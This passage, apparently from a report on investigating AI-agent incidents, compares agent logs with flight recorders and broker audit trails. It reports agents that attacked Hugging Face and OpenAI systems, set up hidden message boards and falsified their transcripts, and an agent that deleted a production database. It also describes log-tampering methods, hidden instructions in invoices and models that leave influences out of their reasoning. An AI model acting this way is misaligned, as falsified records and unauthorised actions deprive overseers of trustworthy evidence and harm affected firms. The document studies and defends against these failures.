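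OpenAI also limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, which left out the message boards its agents had created in May and their later attacks on OpenAI's own systems. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident and the way training had produced the behaviour. The investigators therefore could not ask why staff let the run of 27 June continue, or whether training a model to be persistent had made an attack like this likely. OpenAI's own report discusses both subjects, but checking that report was not part of the inquiry.

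OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning text. OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish 30 of them, and they paraphrased the rest. It also withheld some figures, including details of how long agents could run, and commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone. The investigators stated that, apart from the omissions they marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers have to trust them on this because they can't compare the two versions.

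Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. Air accident investigators don't risk losing access to the next crash by writing a critical report, because airlines have to hand over the recorders. OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary, and the next company whose agents break into someone else's systems could offer narrower terms or invite nobody.

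## Can an agent's log be protected from tampering?

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI supplied the transcripts that outside investigators read, and its agents had falsified some entries. Air accident investigators rarely face either problem. A manufacturer builds and seals the flight recorder, pilots cannot rewrite its data, and a government laboratory opens it after a crash. An airline can lose a recording by letting the device overwrite it, but it has no practical way to alter the recording's contents.

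The operator of an AI agent usually writes, stores and opens the log itself. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares such a log to a logbook that the crew keeps. The logbook may be accurate, but its readers have to trust the crew.

### Whether the harness is a flight recorder

Some people in the industry think agents already have a flight recorder. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, has drafted a scheme under which members would report agent incidents and preserve the evidence. Justin Boitano, a vice president of Nvidia, which belongs to the alliance, said the harness, "which has visibility into everything the agent is doing, is the flight recorder", according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*.

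Boitano is right about the harness's position, since the model's inputs and tool calls all pass through it. But the harness also runs the agent, and the operator controls the harness. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched sixteen agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build harnesses, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. They found none. Three frameworks kept a log that only allowed additions, but the framework itself wrote it. The other thirteen kept nothing of the kind. An AI model did the searching, and a second model from another company agreed with it on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks.

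A harness can also fail to record something it receives. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, requests a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found gaps from rejected replies in 19 of 28 runs with one model, though each log looked complete. They judged that 33 of 365 unaltered logs from five harnesses would mislead a reader, and nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent. A reader could not have told from a log alone whether it was one of them.

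### What the operator and the agent could gain

An operator has the most to gain from tampering with a log after an incident. In the dental case, the bookkeeping firm could replace the wrong account number in its log with the right one to shift suspicion to the payments company. It could also add an approval that the practice's manager never gave. The firm owns the machines, the storage and any keys, so it has the access and time to make such changes.

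An agent has no money at stake, but it may have a reason to change its log while it is still working. Developers often reward a model in training for passing a check, and the checker may read the log. The agents that attacked Hugging Face believed that their checker read their logs. An agent could also delete an entry that might lead someone to stop it.

An agent can act only through its tools, so whether it can tamper with its log depends on where the harness stores it. If the log is a file on the machine where the agent runs commands, the agent may be able to edit it like any other file. An intruder who takes over that machine can do the same. The operator can protect the log from agents and intruders on its own, but someone else must protect it from the operator.

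### Storage beyond the agent's reach

The simplest defence is to send each entry to a separate machine where entries can be added but not changed or deleted. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that decides whether an agent may make a tool call and logs each decision on a different machine from the agent. The software running the agent holds none of the keys.

This protects the log from the agent, but the operator's own administrators may still be able to rewrite it. Cloud companies sell write-once storage that reduces that risk. Under the strictest setting of Amazon's version, even the customer's chief administrator cannot delete an entry before a set date without closing the whole account. Such storage offers no protection if the operator edits an entry before sending it.

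Storing logs permanently can conflict with privacy laws that entitle people to have their data erased. aiAuthZ encrypts the contents of each entry, deletes them after a set period and keeps only their hashes. An auditor can still confirm that a decision took place and what it was, but can no longer read the material behind it.

### Four linked entries

A hash chain exposes changes to old entries because each entry's fingerprint covers both the entry and the fingerprint before it. The earlier toy fingerprint (the last two digits of the sum of each digit times its position) is enough to show how this works.

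Suppose the bookkeeping firm's harness logs four numbers: the invoice number, the amount, the account to pay and the reference that the payments company returns. The harness adds the previous entry's fingerprint to the end of each number, or 00 for the first entry, and then calculates the new fingerprint. For the second entry, 3800 followed by 25 gives 380025. Multiplying each digit by its position gives 3, 16, 0, 0, 10 and 30, which add up to 59.

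Suppose the invoice agent misreads the last digit of the supplier's account number, an 8, as a 3, and an employee later corrects the log to hide the mistake.

| Entry | Number in the log | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoice 5521 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | Amount 3800 | 59 | 59 |
| 3 | Account 40718263, edited to 40718268 | 82 | 22 |
| 4 | Payment reference 7046 | 95 | 65 |

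If the employee leaves 82 beside the edited account number, anyone who repeats the calculation will notice that it should be 22. If the employee changes it to 22, the fourth entry's fingerprint, 95, no longer fits, because the harness calculated it using 82. The employee therefore has to recalculate every later fingerprint.

An employee who edits a log can use a computer to recalculate its chain of fingerprints almost instantly. A stronger hash function such as SHA-256 would not prevent this, because the employee replaces the old fingerprints with correct new ones and does not need to find a second input that matches an old one. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening AI agents that design genetic sequences, acknowledges this weakness in its own log. Whoever controls both the log and the program that checks it can rebuild the chain from any point.

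Shortening the log is easier. If the employee deletes the fourth entry, the first three form a valid chain ending in 82. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on robots controlled by language models, adds that an attacker can delete the whole log or replace it with a new chain. Only someone who already knew that the log had four entries and ended in 95 could detect all these changes.

### Signing keys that the recorder destroys

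A forger cannot rebuild a chain if each entry needs a signature and the forger lacks the signing key. A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed the entry and that nobody has altered it since. However, *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) points out that a person who holds the key can sign a false record and no later check will detect it.

The key also tends to sit on the machine that writes the log, where an intruder can steal it. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a remedy in 1999. The machine and a trusted outsider start with the same secret. After each entry, the machine runs its current key through a hash function to produce the next key, then erases the old one. An intruder who breaks in on Thursday cannot run the hash backwards to recover Tuesday's key, so they cannot forge Tuesday's entries. The outsider can regenerate every key from the starting secret and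 check the whole log.

The method does not protect entries written after the break-in. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, accept the same limit for their system. The method is also weak against the operator, who could copy the first key before the machine erases it. The outsider would need some assurance that this had not happened, such as evidence that the key had never left a security chip.

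### Lodging a fingerprint with an outsider

An operator cannot rebuild a chain without being detected if somebody else has its last fingerprint. Each evening, the bookkeeping firm could email the dental practice the number of entries in the log and the latest fingerprint. If the fourth entry's fingerprint was 65 two weeks later, it would not match the 95 in the practice's inbox. With a real hash function, the email would reveal nothing useful about the firm's other clients. It also could not be used to recover the original entry, which would require a full copy of the log.

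An attacker can still alter anything written since the last fingerprint was sent. *AuthGuard-R* suggests sending one after every sensitive action in a high-risk system, or once per mission in a low-risk simulator.

The outsider can be a timestamping service, for example, which signs a fingerprint together with the time to show that the fingerprint existed by then. The checker has to choose which services to trust, because anyone can set one up and sign whatever time they like (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026, *NovaFabric*, the project's longer technical report).

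An operator could keep two versions of a chain, show one to its customer and the other to a regulator, and both would pass every check. A shared public log makes this difficult if independent witnesses sign its latest state.

Bindschaedler and colleagues send fingerprints to a public blockchain, which they argue is the only option that works between firms that have not agreed on a witness in advance. This matters less for the four firms in the dental chain, which do business with one another and could name a timestamping service in their contracts. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that this may be cheaper and simpler. A blockchain also holds only the fingerprint, so an investigator still needs someone to keep the log and hand it over.

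### Hardware attestation

The fingerprints don't show what software produced the entries. An operator might claim to run an approved model and harness while running altered versions of both. Hardware attestation addresses this with a signed statement from a chip about the software on the machine. As the computer starts, the system takes a hash of each program it loads, and the chip combines these hashes into a value that software cannot later set as it chooses. The chip signs this value with a key that it does not release, and an independent checker compares the value with the one the approved software should produce. The checker also supplies a fresh random number for the chip to sign, so the operator cannot reuse an old statement.

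Sokolov proposes including the hash of a log entry in the same signed statement, which ties the entry to the machine's state. In a small test, the checker accepted a machine in the approved state and detected a change in the value representing the model. It rejected both an old answer and a forged log entry presented with a genuine answer.

The test shows that the steps fit together but provides little evidence about real security. Sokolov, the preprint's only author, used a program that imitates the chip, a simplified checker, an invented log entry and a dummy value in place of the model's hash. Real attestation also requires trust in the chip's manufacturer, and someone has to include the model in what the chip measures.

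Attestation would not have exposed the gaps in SWE-agent's logs. Dai and colleagues ran the harness unmodified, so a chip would have correctly confirmed that the approved software was running, even while that software dropped log entries. Attestation is more useful once outsiders have checked the harness for such gaps, because the operator then cannot secretly swap in a version that keeps less accurate logs.

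### Two recorder prototypes

Bindschaedler and colleagues' Agent Flight Recorder saves eight kinds of information about each action, including what the agent proposed, who approved it, what actually ran, what changed, and which agent delegated the work. It leaves out the model's reasoning text, partly because model providers may forbid logging it. A log of the Hugging Face attack in this format would have lacked the best evidence of the agents' motives.

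The recorder links the entries, groups them in batches of 100, and sends one fingerprint for each batch to the blockchain. Recording an entry typically took about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. The slowest 1% of entries took around 30 milliseconds because finishing a batch takes extra work, but that is still short compared with the time a model takes to reply. Recording 100,000 entries would cost an estimated $2.30 on a cheap network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself, based on computing work measured on a test network and assumed prices.

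They then tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten different positions. Linked hashes alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed changes to the last entry, because no later entry was linked to it. Grouping the entries into batches exposed those changes too. Only the outside fingerprints revealed a second, conflicting version of the log. Almost all of the data were synthetic, with just 38 events from real agent runs, and they did not compare their system with a timestamping service.

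Seyedkazemi Ardebili's NovaFabric intercepts an agent's calls to models and tools without changing the agent's logic, then signs the record of the whole run. Sealing a run is optional. The checker caught all three kinds of tampering in the test: changing a field, removing the seal and altering the timestamp. Each run's record takes about 76 kilobytes. Runs took 3.2% longer on average with recording on, but the margin of error ranged from about 10% faster to 17% slower, so the effect on speed is unclear.

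NovaFabric's most useful results are about its own failures. An early version recorded no model calls at all because its developer had attached the recording code to the wrong place. Another appeared to work normally but lost every record of network traffic, file changes and human approvals. After repairs, the recorder captured on average about 65% of the kinds of evidence that each test scenario called for. It was never built to capture some of the missing kinds, so this does not mean that it lost 35% of events. The October report also discloses that, before the latest release, the checker could accept a genuine timestamp that someone had altered to cover a different record.

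NovaFabric is a self-published, single-author project. Its test data are not public, and no independent party has yet tried its procedure for outside verification. By default, the agent keeps running without a complete record if the recorder has a fault. That suits a developer looking for bugs, but a payments company might prefer its agent to stop.

### False entries and missing actions

All of these defences protect a log only after it is written. Dai and colleagues added linked hashes to the log of a harness called aider, then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash checks passed in all 28 runs.

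*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example of an action missing from a log. A firm says that a person approves every email with an attachment that its agent sends outside the company. The agent's signed log lists three such emails and passes every check, but the firm's mail gateway, which all outgoing mail must pass through, shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account.

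Zhao proves that no check of the agent's log alone can settle the firm's claim that every email had approval. Suppose the agent sent two emails in March, both with approval. Now suppose it also sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log, its signatures and any fingerprints stored externally would be the same in both cases. Disproving the claim is easier, because it takes only one genuine email with no matching entry in a complete list of approvals.

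A second record, written by something other than the harness, can expose some omissions and false entries. Dai and colleagues placed a program between the harness and the model to copy every message, and logged each process that started and each file that changed. A mechanical comparison then looked for entries that appeared in only one of the two records. On one set of runs, for which the comparison rules were fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations. In 84 unaltered logs it reported no false additions, and it reported omissions in 15 of them, which SWE-agent had in fact made. AI models and people who had only the log did much worse on a similar set. The best AI reader spotted about half of the altered logs while rarely suspecting sound ones, and panels of three people spotted 37%.

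The comparison needs careful rules. On an earlier set of 115 unaltered logs, the rules written in advance wrongly flagged 37, and the researchers cut this to one by adding exceptions afterwards. They also gave an AI model the rules and asked it to add 100 false entries that the comparison would miss. It succeeded 35 times by repeating a genuine sentence from the log. A stricter rule blocked that method but flagged two of 21 sound logs from one harness. All the tasks involved programming and lasted at most seven minutes.

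An operator could falsify the second record too. The model's provider may hold another copy to check it against, and in this experiment all 708 stored calls matched the second record exactly. That check isn't available if the customer has arranged for the provider to store nothing.

The second record would have helped in the dental case. The bookkeeping firm's harness discarded the invoice, but it first had to send the invoice's contents to the model, so a program copying that traffic would have kept them. The program would also have kept the contents of a forged invoice. And if an agent had paid someone through an account that neither record covered, the two logs would have matched, with the payment missing from both.

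## Can a task be traced through agents at several firms?

When a task passes between firms, each firm's log can serve as a second record of what the other did, if someone can match the two logs. Shared numbers like those that link US brokers' reports would resolve some of the questions about the dental practice's lost payment that the four firms' logs left open.

### The steriliser purchase in eight records

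Suppose the four firms had agreed that both sides would report every handover, as brokers do. The firm handing over a task would give it a number and send the receiving firm that number and the parent task's number. The receiving firm would report both numbers. The purchase would then have left this trail, where the letter in each number stands for the firm that issued it.

| | Firm and agent | Event | Task | Parent task | Time on that firm's clock | Authorised by |
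|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dental practice, purchasing agent | Received order for a steriliser | D-1 | None | 09:00:00.0 | Practice manager |
| 2 | Dental practice, purchasing agent | Sent purchase to procurement firm | D-2 | D-1 | 09:00:06.0 | Manager's order, up to £4,000 |
| 3 | Procurement firm, sourcing agent | Accepted purchase | D-2 | D-1 | 09:00:06.9 | Contract with the practice |
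| 4 | Procurement firm, sourcing agent | Sent invoice to bookkeeping firm | P-7 | D-2 | 09:04:40.0 | Rule: send invoices for settlement |
| 5 | Bookkeeping firm, invoice agent | Accepted invoice | P-7 | D-2 | 09:04:39.4 | Contract with the procurement firm |
| 6 | Bookkeeping firm, invoice agent | Sent payment instruction to payments company | B-31 | P-7 | 09:04:58.0 | Rule: pay invoices that match an order |
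| 7 | Payments company, payment agent | Accepted instruction | B-31 | P-7 | 09:04:58.5 | Contract with the bookkeeping firm |
| 8 | Payments company, payment agent | Paid £3,800 to account 40718263 | M-90 | B-31 | 09:05:02.6 | Rule: pay up to £10,000 without review |

An investigator who starts with the payment can follow the parent numbers from B-31 back through P-7, D-2 and D-1 to the manager's order.

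The trail does not show where the wrong account number came from. To trace it, each side would also have to report a hash of the document it sent or received. If the hashes in records 4 and 5 matched, the invoice had not changed between the two firms, so either the procurement firm had sent a bad invoice or the invoice agent had mishandled a good one.

Published log formats already contain most of these columns. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the time, the task and its parent, the agents on both sides, the permissions and the outcome, but has no field for who approved the step. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording the source of the instruction, the approval and what changed as a result at every handover. Neither format combines the records of four separate firms.

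### When the clocks disagree

According to the table, the bookkeeping firm accepted the invoice 0.6 seconds before the procurement firm sent it. The task numbers still give the true order, so the investigator can tell that the bookkeeping firm's clock is at least 0.6 seconds behind the procurement firm's.

Clocks matter more when no handover connects two events. Suppose the manager cancelled the purchase at 09:05:02.0 by the practice's clock, and the payment went out at 09:05:02.6 by the payments company's clock, apparently 0.6 seconds too late. If the firms had agreed only to keep their clocks within one second of official time, the practice's clock could have been a second slow and the payments company's a second fast. The payment would then have left 1.4 seconds before the cancellation, or 2.6 seconds after it if the errors were reversed. Nobody could tell from the records whether the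 practice still wanted the machine when the money went out. With clocks accurate to 50 milliseconds, the limit for US brokers, the payment would have followed the cancellation by between 0.5 and 0.7 seconds.

An investigator can sometimes narrow the range without better clocks if messages went in both directions. Suppose the bookkeeping firm sent the procurement firm a confirmation at 09:05:10.0 by its own clock, and it arrived at 09:05:11.1 by the procurement firm's clock. No message can arrive before it leaves, so the procurement firm's clock was at most 1.1 seconds ahead. The investigator already knows from the invoice that it was at least 0.6 seconds ahead. The practice and the payments company exchanged no messages, so the investigator would have to add up the ranges for each pair of firms between them, and the uncertainty grows with the length of the chain.

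A one-second limit would still be adequate for most disputes, since a model often takes longer than that to reply.

### One record missing

If the bookkeeping firm never files record 5, an investigator can still connect the records on either side of it, because record 4 lists the firm as the recipient of P-7 and record 6 lists P-7 as the parent of the payment instruction. The investigator can easily see the gap and knows whom to ask. But the trail lacks the hash that the firm should have reported on receiving the invoice. If the account number in the payment differs from the one on the procurement firm's copy, the investigator cannot tell from the trail whether the invoice changed on the way or the invoice agent misread it.

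If only receivers reported, record 4 would be missing too. A real task number would probably be a random string without a helpful letter, so the investigator would have nothing to connect the two halves of the trail.

Reporting from both sides does not protect the first and last records, because only one firm reports each of them. Only the practice reports the manager's order, so without record 1 nobody could show whether she had asked for the steriliser and set the £4,000 limit, or whether the agent had started buying on its own. Only the payments company reports the payment, so without record 8 an investigator would need a bank statement to show that the money had left.

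Signatures can protect the beginning of the chain. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) describes a design in which the user names the agents allowed to work on the task and sets a deadline. Each agent splits the task into the part it will do and the part it will pass on, then signs a message linked by hash to the one before. An auditor can detect a changed, reordered or missing message in the middle and can tell which agent was responsible for each step. No agent can extend the deadline or admit another agent without detection. The manager could have used such a list to restrict the purchase to firms she knew. But the design only covers tasks passed along a single line of agents, and an agent can still act without sending a message about it.

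### Who would collect the records

The Consolidated Audit Trail has a central processor that receives every broker's reports, but the four firms in the dental case have only contracts with their neighbours. Tomašev and colleagues note that when agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A may have no contract with C and no way to monitor it. They suggest that A should monitor how well B monitors C. In the dental case, the practice would ask the procurement firm for evidence that it was checking the bookkeeping firm, and rely on the bookkeeping firm to check the payments company. If one firm were careless, every firm before it in the chain would lack reliable information about what came after.

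*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the party receiving an agent's action should sign a receipt for it. The receiver encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log. In the dental case, the bookkeeping firm could not forge the payments company's receipt, even though it controls the machine that runs the invoice agent. Unlike the brokers' system, however, this scheme provides a record only from the receiver. A receiver that made a mistake has a reason to sign a false receipt, and one that has not joined the scheme leaves no receipt. The dental practice would also need the bookkeeping firm's help to read the receipt, because the payments company would have encrypted it for that firm.

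The receiver, by contrast, sees too little of what came before. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) notes that a firm receiving a request cannot see the employee's original instruction, the limits on the agent, or whether a tool altered the task along the way. It suggests a shared document that identifies the task and the firms taking part. Independent services add statements to it about who had what authority and what each agent did, and each firm decides which services it trusts. The payments company could then have seen that the manager wanted the usual supplier, and might have questioned an account that the supplier had never used. But the practice would have had to let a company it had never heard of see some of its business.

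### Whether each step needs a name

Only one row of the table names a person as the authority for a step. In the others, the authority is that person's order, a contract or a standing rule. EU trade reports can list either a person or an algorithm as the decision-maker, but have only one identifier for each decision. If agent records had to name a person at every step, the payments company might enter its head of operations, who approved the £10,000 limit two years earlier and never saw the payment. An investigator would then know whom to ask about the limit, but could wrongly infer that a person had considered this payment.

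An investigator could use the agent's name and version to retrieve every payment that version had prepared and check whether it had garbled other account numbers.

Sometimes the most useful thing to record is the permission an agent acted under. In May 2026 an agent at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database along with its backups. According to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, the chief executive claimed that the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking anyone. Recording that permission would make it possible to find whoever granted it, which would explain more than the name of the employee who started the task. A good record would therefore name the agent, the permission and the person who granted it, and note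 separately whether anyone reviewed the specific action.

A single name is also a poor fit for a group decision. In an example from *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed refund is too large for one reviewer to approve. Authorised reviewers vote, some votes can count for more than others, and the decision passes once the total reaches a threshold. The system stores the result, and the task that issues the credit refers back to it. Such a record would fit the Frankfurt bank's investment committee, which could not go into the EU field.

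Some log entries name an account or a stand-in instead of the agent that did the work. If the purchasing agent logs in with the manager's password, the practice's log will show the manager doing things she never saw. Nitin Pillai of the security company Appgate told a conference in December 2026 that each agent should have its own identity, according to MeriTalk's *AI Agents Could Become Agencies’ ‘Most Dangerous Insider Threat,’ Experts Warn*. Appgate has a commercial interest in the subject, but the advice is sensible. The CHAP design has a similar problem when another organisation's agent takes part. A local stand-in signs the entries on the remote agent's behalf and links them to the task number used between the two organisations. The local record is complete, but an investigator has to go to the other organisation to find out which agent did the work.

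Even when a real person approves an action, the approval may be nominal. A clerk who approves 400 payments in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and the log entry looks the same whether or not the clerk read the invoice.

### How agents differ from brokers

Brokers' reports are easy to match partly because an order has few parts, and both sides understand "buy 200 shares at no more than $50" in the same way. The practice's manager, however, asked for the "usual supplier". She meant the company she had bought from for ten years, but the sourcing agent chose the one that the procurement firm used most. The practice and the procurement firm could both report her exact words, with matching hashes, and the trail would be complete without showing the misunderstanding.

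*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that passes a travel request to a booking agent. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office. This is usually true and nothing in the request contradicts it, so the agent books the trip, but this traveller is a contractor. The paper recommends a form with fixed fields, so that the agent stops and asks when the departure airport and cabin class are blank. It also recommends logging what each agent inferred as well as what it received, so that an investigator can find where a made-up detail entered the chain. Forms suit travel bookings and payments, where someone can list the necessary details in advance, but they are harder to design for a request to research a market or fix a program.

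Brokers also need a licence, and the regulator can fine those that fail to report. But any company can run an agent, and a bookkeeping firm abroad could refuse to hand over its records. Securities regulators can make an exchange report for some foreign firms that don't, but agents often deal with one another directly, without an exchange. NIST, the US standards institute, launched an initiative on AI agents in February 2026. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes it as industry-led and likely to produce voluntary guidelines. Those could give firms a common vocabulary for their records, but would not require anyone to keep records.

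Undeclared channels are probably the hardest problem. Comparing the sender's and receiver's reports reveals an omission only if one of them files. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no reason to declare their message board, either as senders or as receivers.

### Payments and production systems

A trail of everything agents do would have the same problem as the US audit trail, whose costs grew as it recorded vast numbers of quotes that led to no trade. In the Hugging Face incident, agents from just one company posted tens of thousands of messages in less than a week.

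*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that its records require little overhead, since each handover adds fewer than 40 lines. That figure covers writing a record but leaves out the work of collecting, linking, correcting and storing the records of many firms.

A cheaper scheme would require a full trail only for tasks that end in certain kinds of action. Payments are the most promising place to start because they have features that other agent tasks lack. Licensed companies handle most payments, and each payment has a payer, a payee and an amount, which leaves little room for interpretation. A supplier that isn't paid will also complain.

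The payment comes last. By the time it left, the other three firms had finished their work, and investigators could trace the task through them only if they had kept their records. A payment rule would therefore have to require every firm in the chain to keep records of its handovers for a few months. The saving comes from leaving those records where they are until a payment goes wrong. The payments company would need to keep the payment's parent number, B-31, and investigators could request the rest one firm at a time. The brokers' association SIFMA wants to treat customers' names in much the same way.

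The PocketOS case also supports requiring a trail when an agent changes systems that customers depend on. This trail would often stay inside one company, so it would not need reports from two sides, but it would need to be stored where the agent can't reach it.

Both triggers would miss many thefts of data. No money moved in the Hugging Face attack. A trigger for sending data outside the company would cover more of these cases, but agents send data outside all the time, so the number of records would grow quickly. An agent or its operator could also evade a threshold by splitting payments. If the rule began at £5,000, they could split a £12,000 payment into three.

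### What the AI INSIGHT Act proposes

Legislators in Washington have so far focused on the networks where agents run. On 18 November 2026, House Republicans introduced the Improving Nonhuman-Agent Security, Identification, Governance, Handling and Traceability Act, or AI INSIGHT Act. It would require federal agencies to identify the AI agents on their networks, monitor them and control their access to systems and data, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

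ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* adds that the bill applies to civilian systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would give the agencies guidance and technical and operational help. The sponsor, Matt Van Epps of Tennessee, said agencies could see which agents were on their networks, restrict each to the access its job requires, watch what it does and shut it off.

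This would help with failures like PocketOS, where one organisation gave an agent too much access, but it would help less with a task that passes through several firms. In the dental case, it would improve the practice's own records and let the practice switch off its purchasing agent, but it would not require the other three firms to report anything. Van Epps describes nothing that would make a contractor account for a task after it left an agency's network. Agencies could still write that duty into their contracts, and they have far more bargaining power than a dental practice.

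A companion bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would set up a board within CISA to find the causes of major cyber and AI incidents. The board would have no power to enforce rules or assign liability. The records that the AI INSIGHT Act requires would be useful evidence for the board.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 9 September, reaches beyond government. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Gottheimer's office, claims that most organisations cannot reliably tell how many unauthorised agents are running in their systems or who built them. The bill would direct NIST to develop standards for discovering, verifying, monitoring and controlling agents. According to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, Gottheimer compared the idea to a car's licence plate. The approach has the same limit as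 a licence plate, which identifies who is responsible for a car but does not record where it has been.

Neither bill is likely to become law in its present form. Both will lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027 unless they pass first. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. Van Epps would have to reintroduce his bill as a member of the minority. Gottheimer will be in the majority, and his bill already has a Republican co-sponsor.

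## Does an agent's written reasoning work like a cockpit voice recording?

An agent's tool calls and their results resemble flight data because they show what happened and in what order. Reasoning text seems to add the reasons, as the pilots' conversation did for Air France 447. In the dental case, the tool call shows the invoice agent ordering a payment to account 40718263. The reasoning text might show whether the agent took that number from the invoice itself or from an instruction hidden in it.

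An investigator who relies on an agent's written reasoning needs to know whether the log contains exactly what the model wrote, and whether that text reflects what led the model to act. The Air India recorder captured one pilot denying that he had cut off the fuel, but even a perfect recording of the denial would not show whether it was true.

### Whether the log matches what the model wrote

A cockpit microphone picks up whatever is audible, but a harness can store reasoning text only if the model's provider supplies it. Some providers give customers a summary instead of the original.

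A log may have been altered even if it contains the agent's original reasoning, as some of the Hugging Face transcripts were. The trick Wijk and colleagues describe made a transcript show a different command from the one the agent had run, which falsified the record of actions but did not change the reasoning.

Signatures, linked hashes and a second copy of the traffic between harness and model can help show that an agent's written reasoning is genuine, but not that it explains the agent's action.

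### Hints that models use but don't mention

Researchers call reasoning text faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its output. Under the definition in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), faithful text must also disclose every factor critical to the conclusion. According to the paper, unfaithful text can still be persuasive, for example when a plausible legal argument masks a bias that the model learned in training.

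The calculations inside a model are hard to interpret, so experimenters often plant an influence and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. In a 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to A, the hint had probably caused the change. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

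Young ran a similar experiment on 12 models that anyone can download. In 41,832 runs, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. An AI judge classified the reasoning text as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of those cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models.

Those percentages depend heavily on the judging method. A different method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three AI models, gave an overall figure of 82.6%. For one model, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was about 75%, nearly double Anthropic's, perhaps because his hints were more explicit, his judging was more lenient or the model had changed since.

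How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They did so 79.4% of the time when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 35.5% of the time when it was presented as the model's own earlier answer. This is somewhat encouraging for investigators looking for rule-breaking, since the written reasoning is more likely to reveal an improper source than an ordinary bias.

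Models' final answers reveal much less than their reasoning text. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which models had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning text mentioned the hint but the answer did not. In 11.8%, neither mentioned it. A log that keeps only an agent's messages to users would therefore lose most of this evidence, as would a recorder that deliberately omits reasoning text, such as Bindschaedler and colleagues' Agent Flight Recorder.

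*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) challenges the test itself, arguing that reasoning text can be faithful without naming the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to look harder at answer A and find good reasons for it. The text would then report real reasons and omit only what prompted the search. This is a reasonable point about faithfulness, but an investigator would still want to know about the hint. If hidden text in an invoice made an agent favour one account, a sensible argument for that account would mislead the investigator.

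### Whether the written steps matter

Another way to test reasoning text is to change it and see whether the answer changes. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that a small model had solved correctly, altered one step of its working (changing a 2 to a 7, for instance), deleted everything after that step and made the model continue.

On school maths problems, the altered step led to a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time. The model usually carried on as if the error weren't there. Wrong answers were more common on general-knowledge questions (22.3%) and a set of hard reasoning problems (40.9%). The researchers made different kinds of changes to the maths problems than to the others, which makes that comparison less reliable, but the pattern held when they made the same kind of change. Changing numbers led to wrong answers 3.9% of the time on school maths and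 64.5% of the time on harder arithmetic.

The written steps therefore seem to have little effect on the result in easy tasks and much more in hard ones. Jia and Mu tested three small models and inserted errors that the models had not made themselves, so the exact percentages may not apply to the large models that run most commercial agents.

Even when some steps matter, a reader may not be able to tell which. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, had small models solve maths problems, then restarted each solution 50 times from every step and counted how often the model reached its original answer. In one solution, two steps looked almost the same because each raised the possibility of an earlier mistake. One had no effect, but the other uncovered a sign error and increased the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

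Such turning points were rare, at about 2% of steps for the model the researchers studied most closely. They asked AI judges to find them from the text alone. The best judge did better than chance but scored only about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Judges trained for the task did fairly well on solutions that ended in a wrong answer and poorly on those that ended in a right one. This difference helps investigators a little, since they mostly read about failures, but part of it may arise because wrong answers often appear suddenly in the last step, which is easy to spot.

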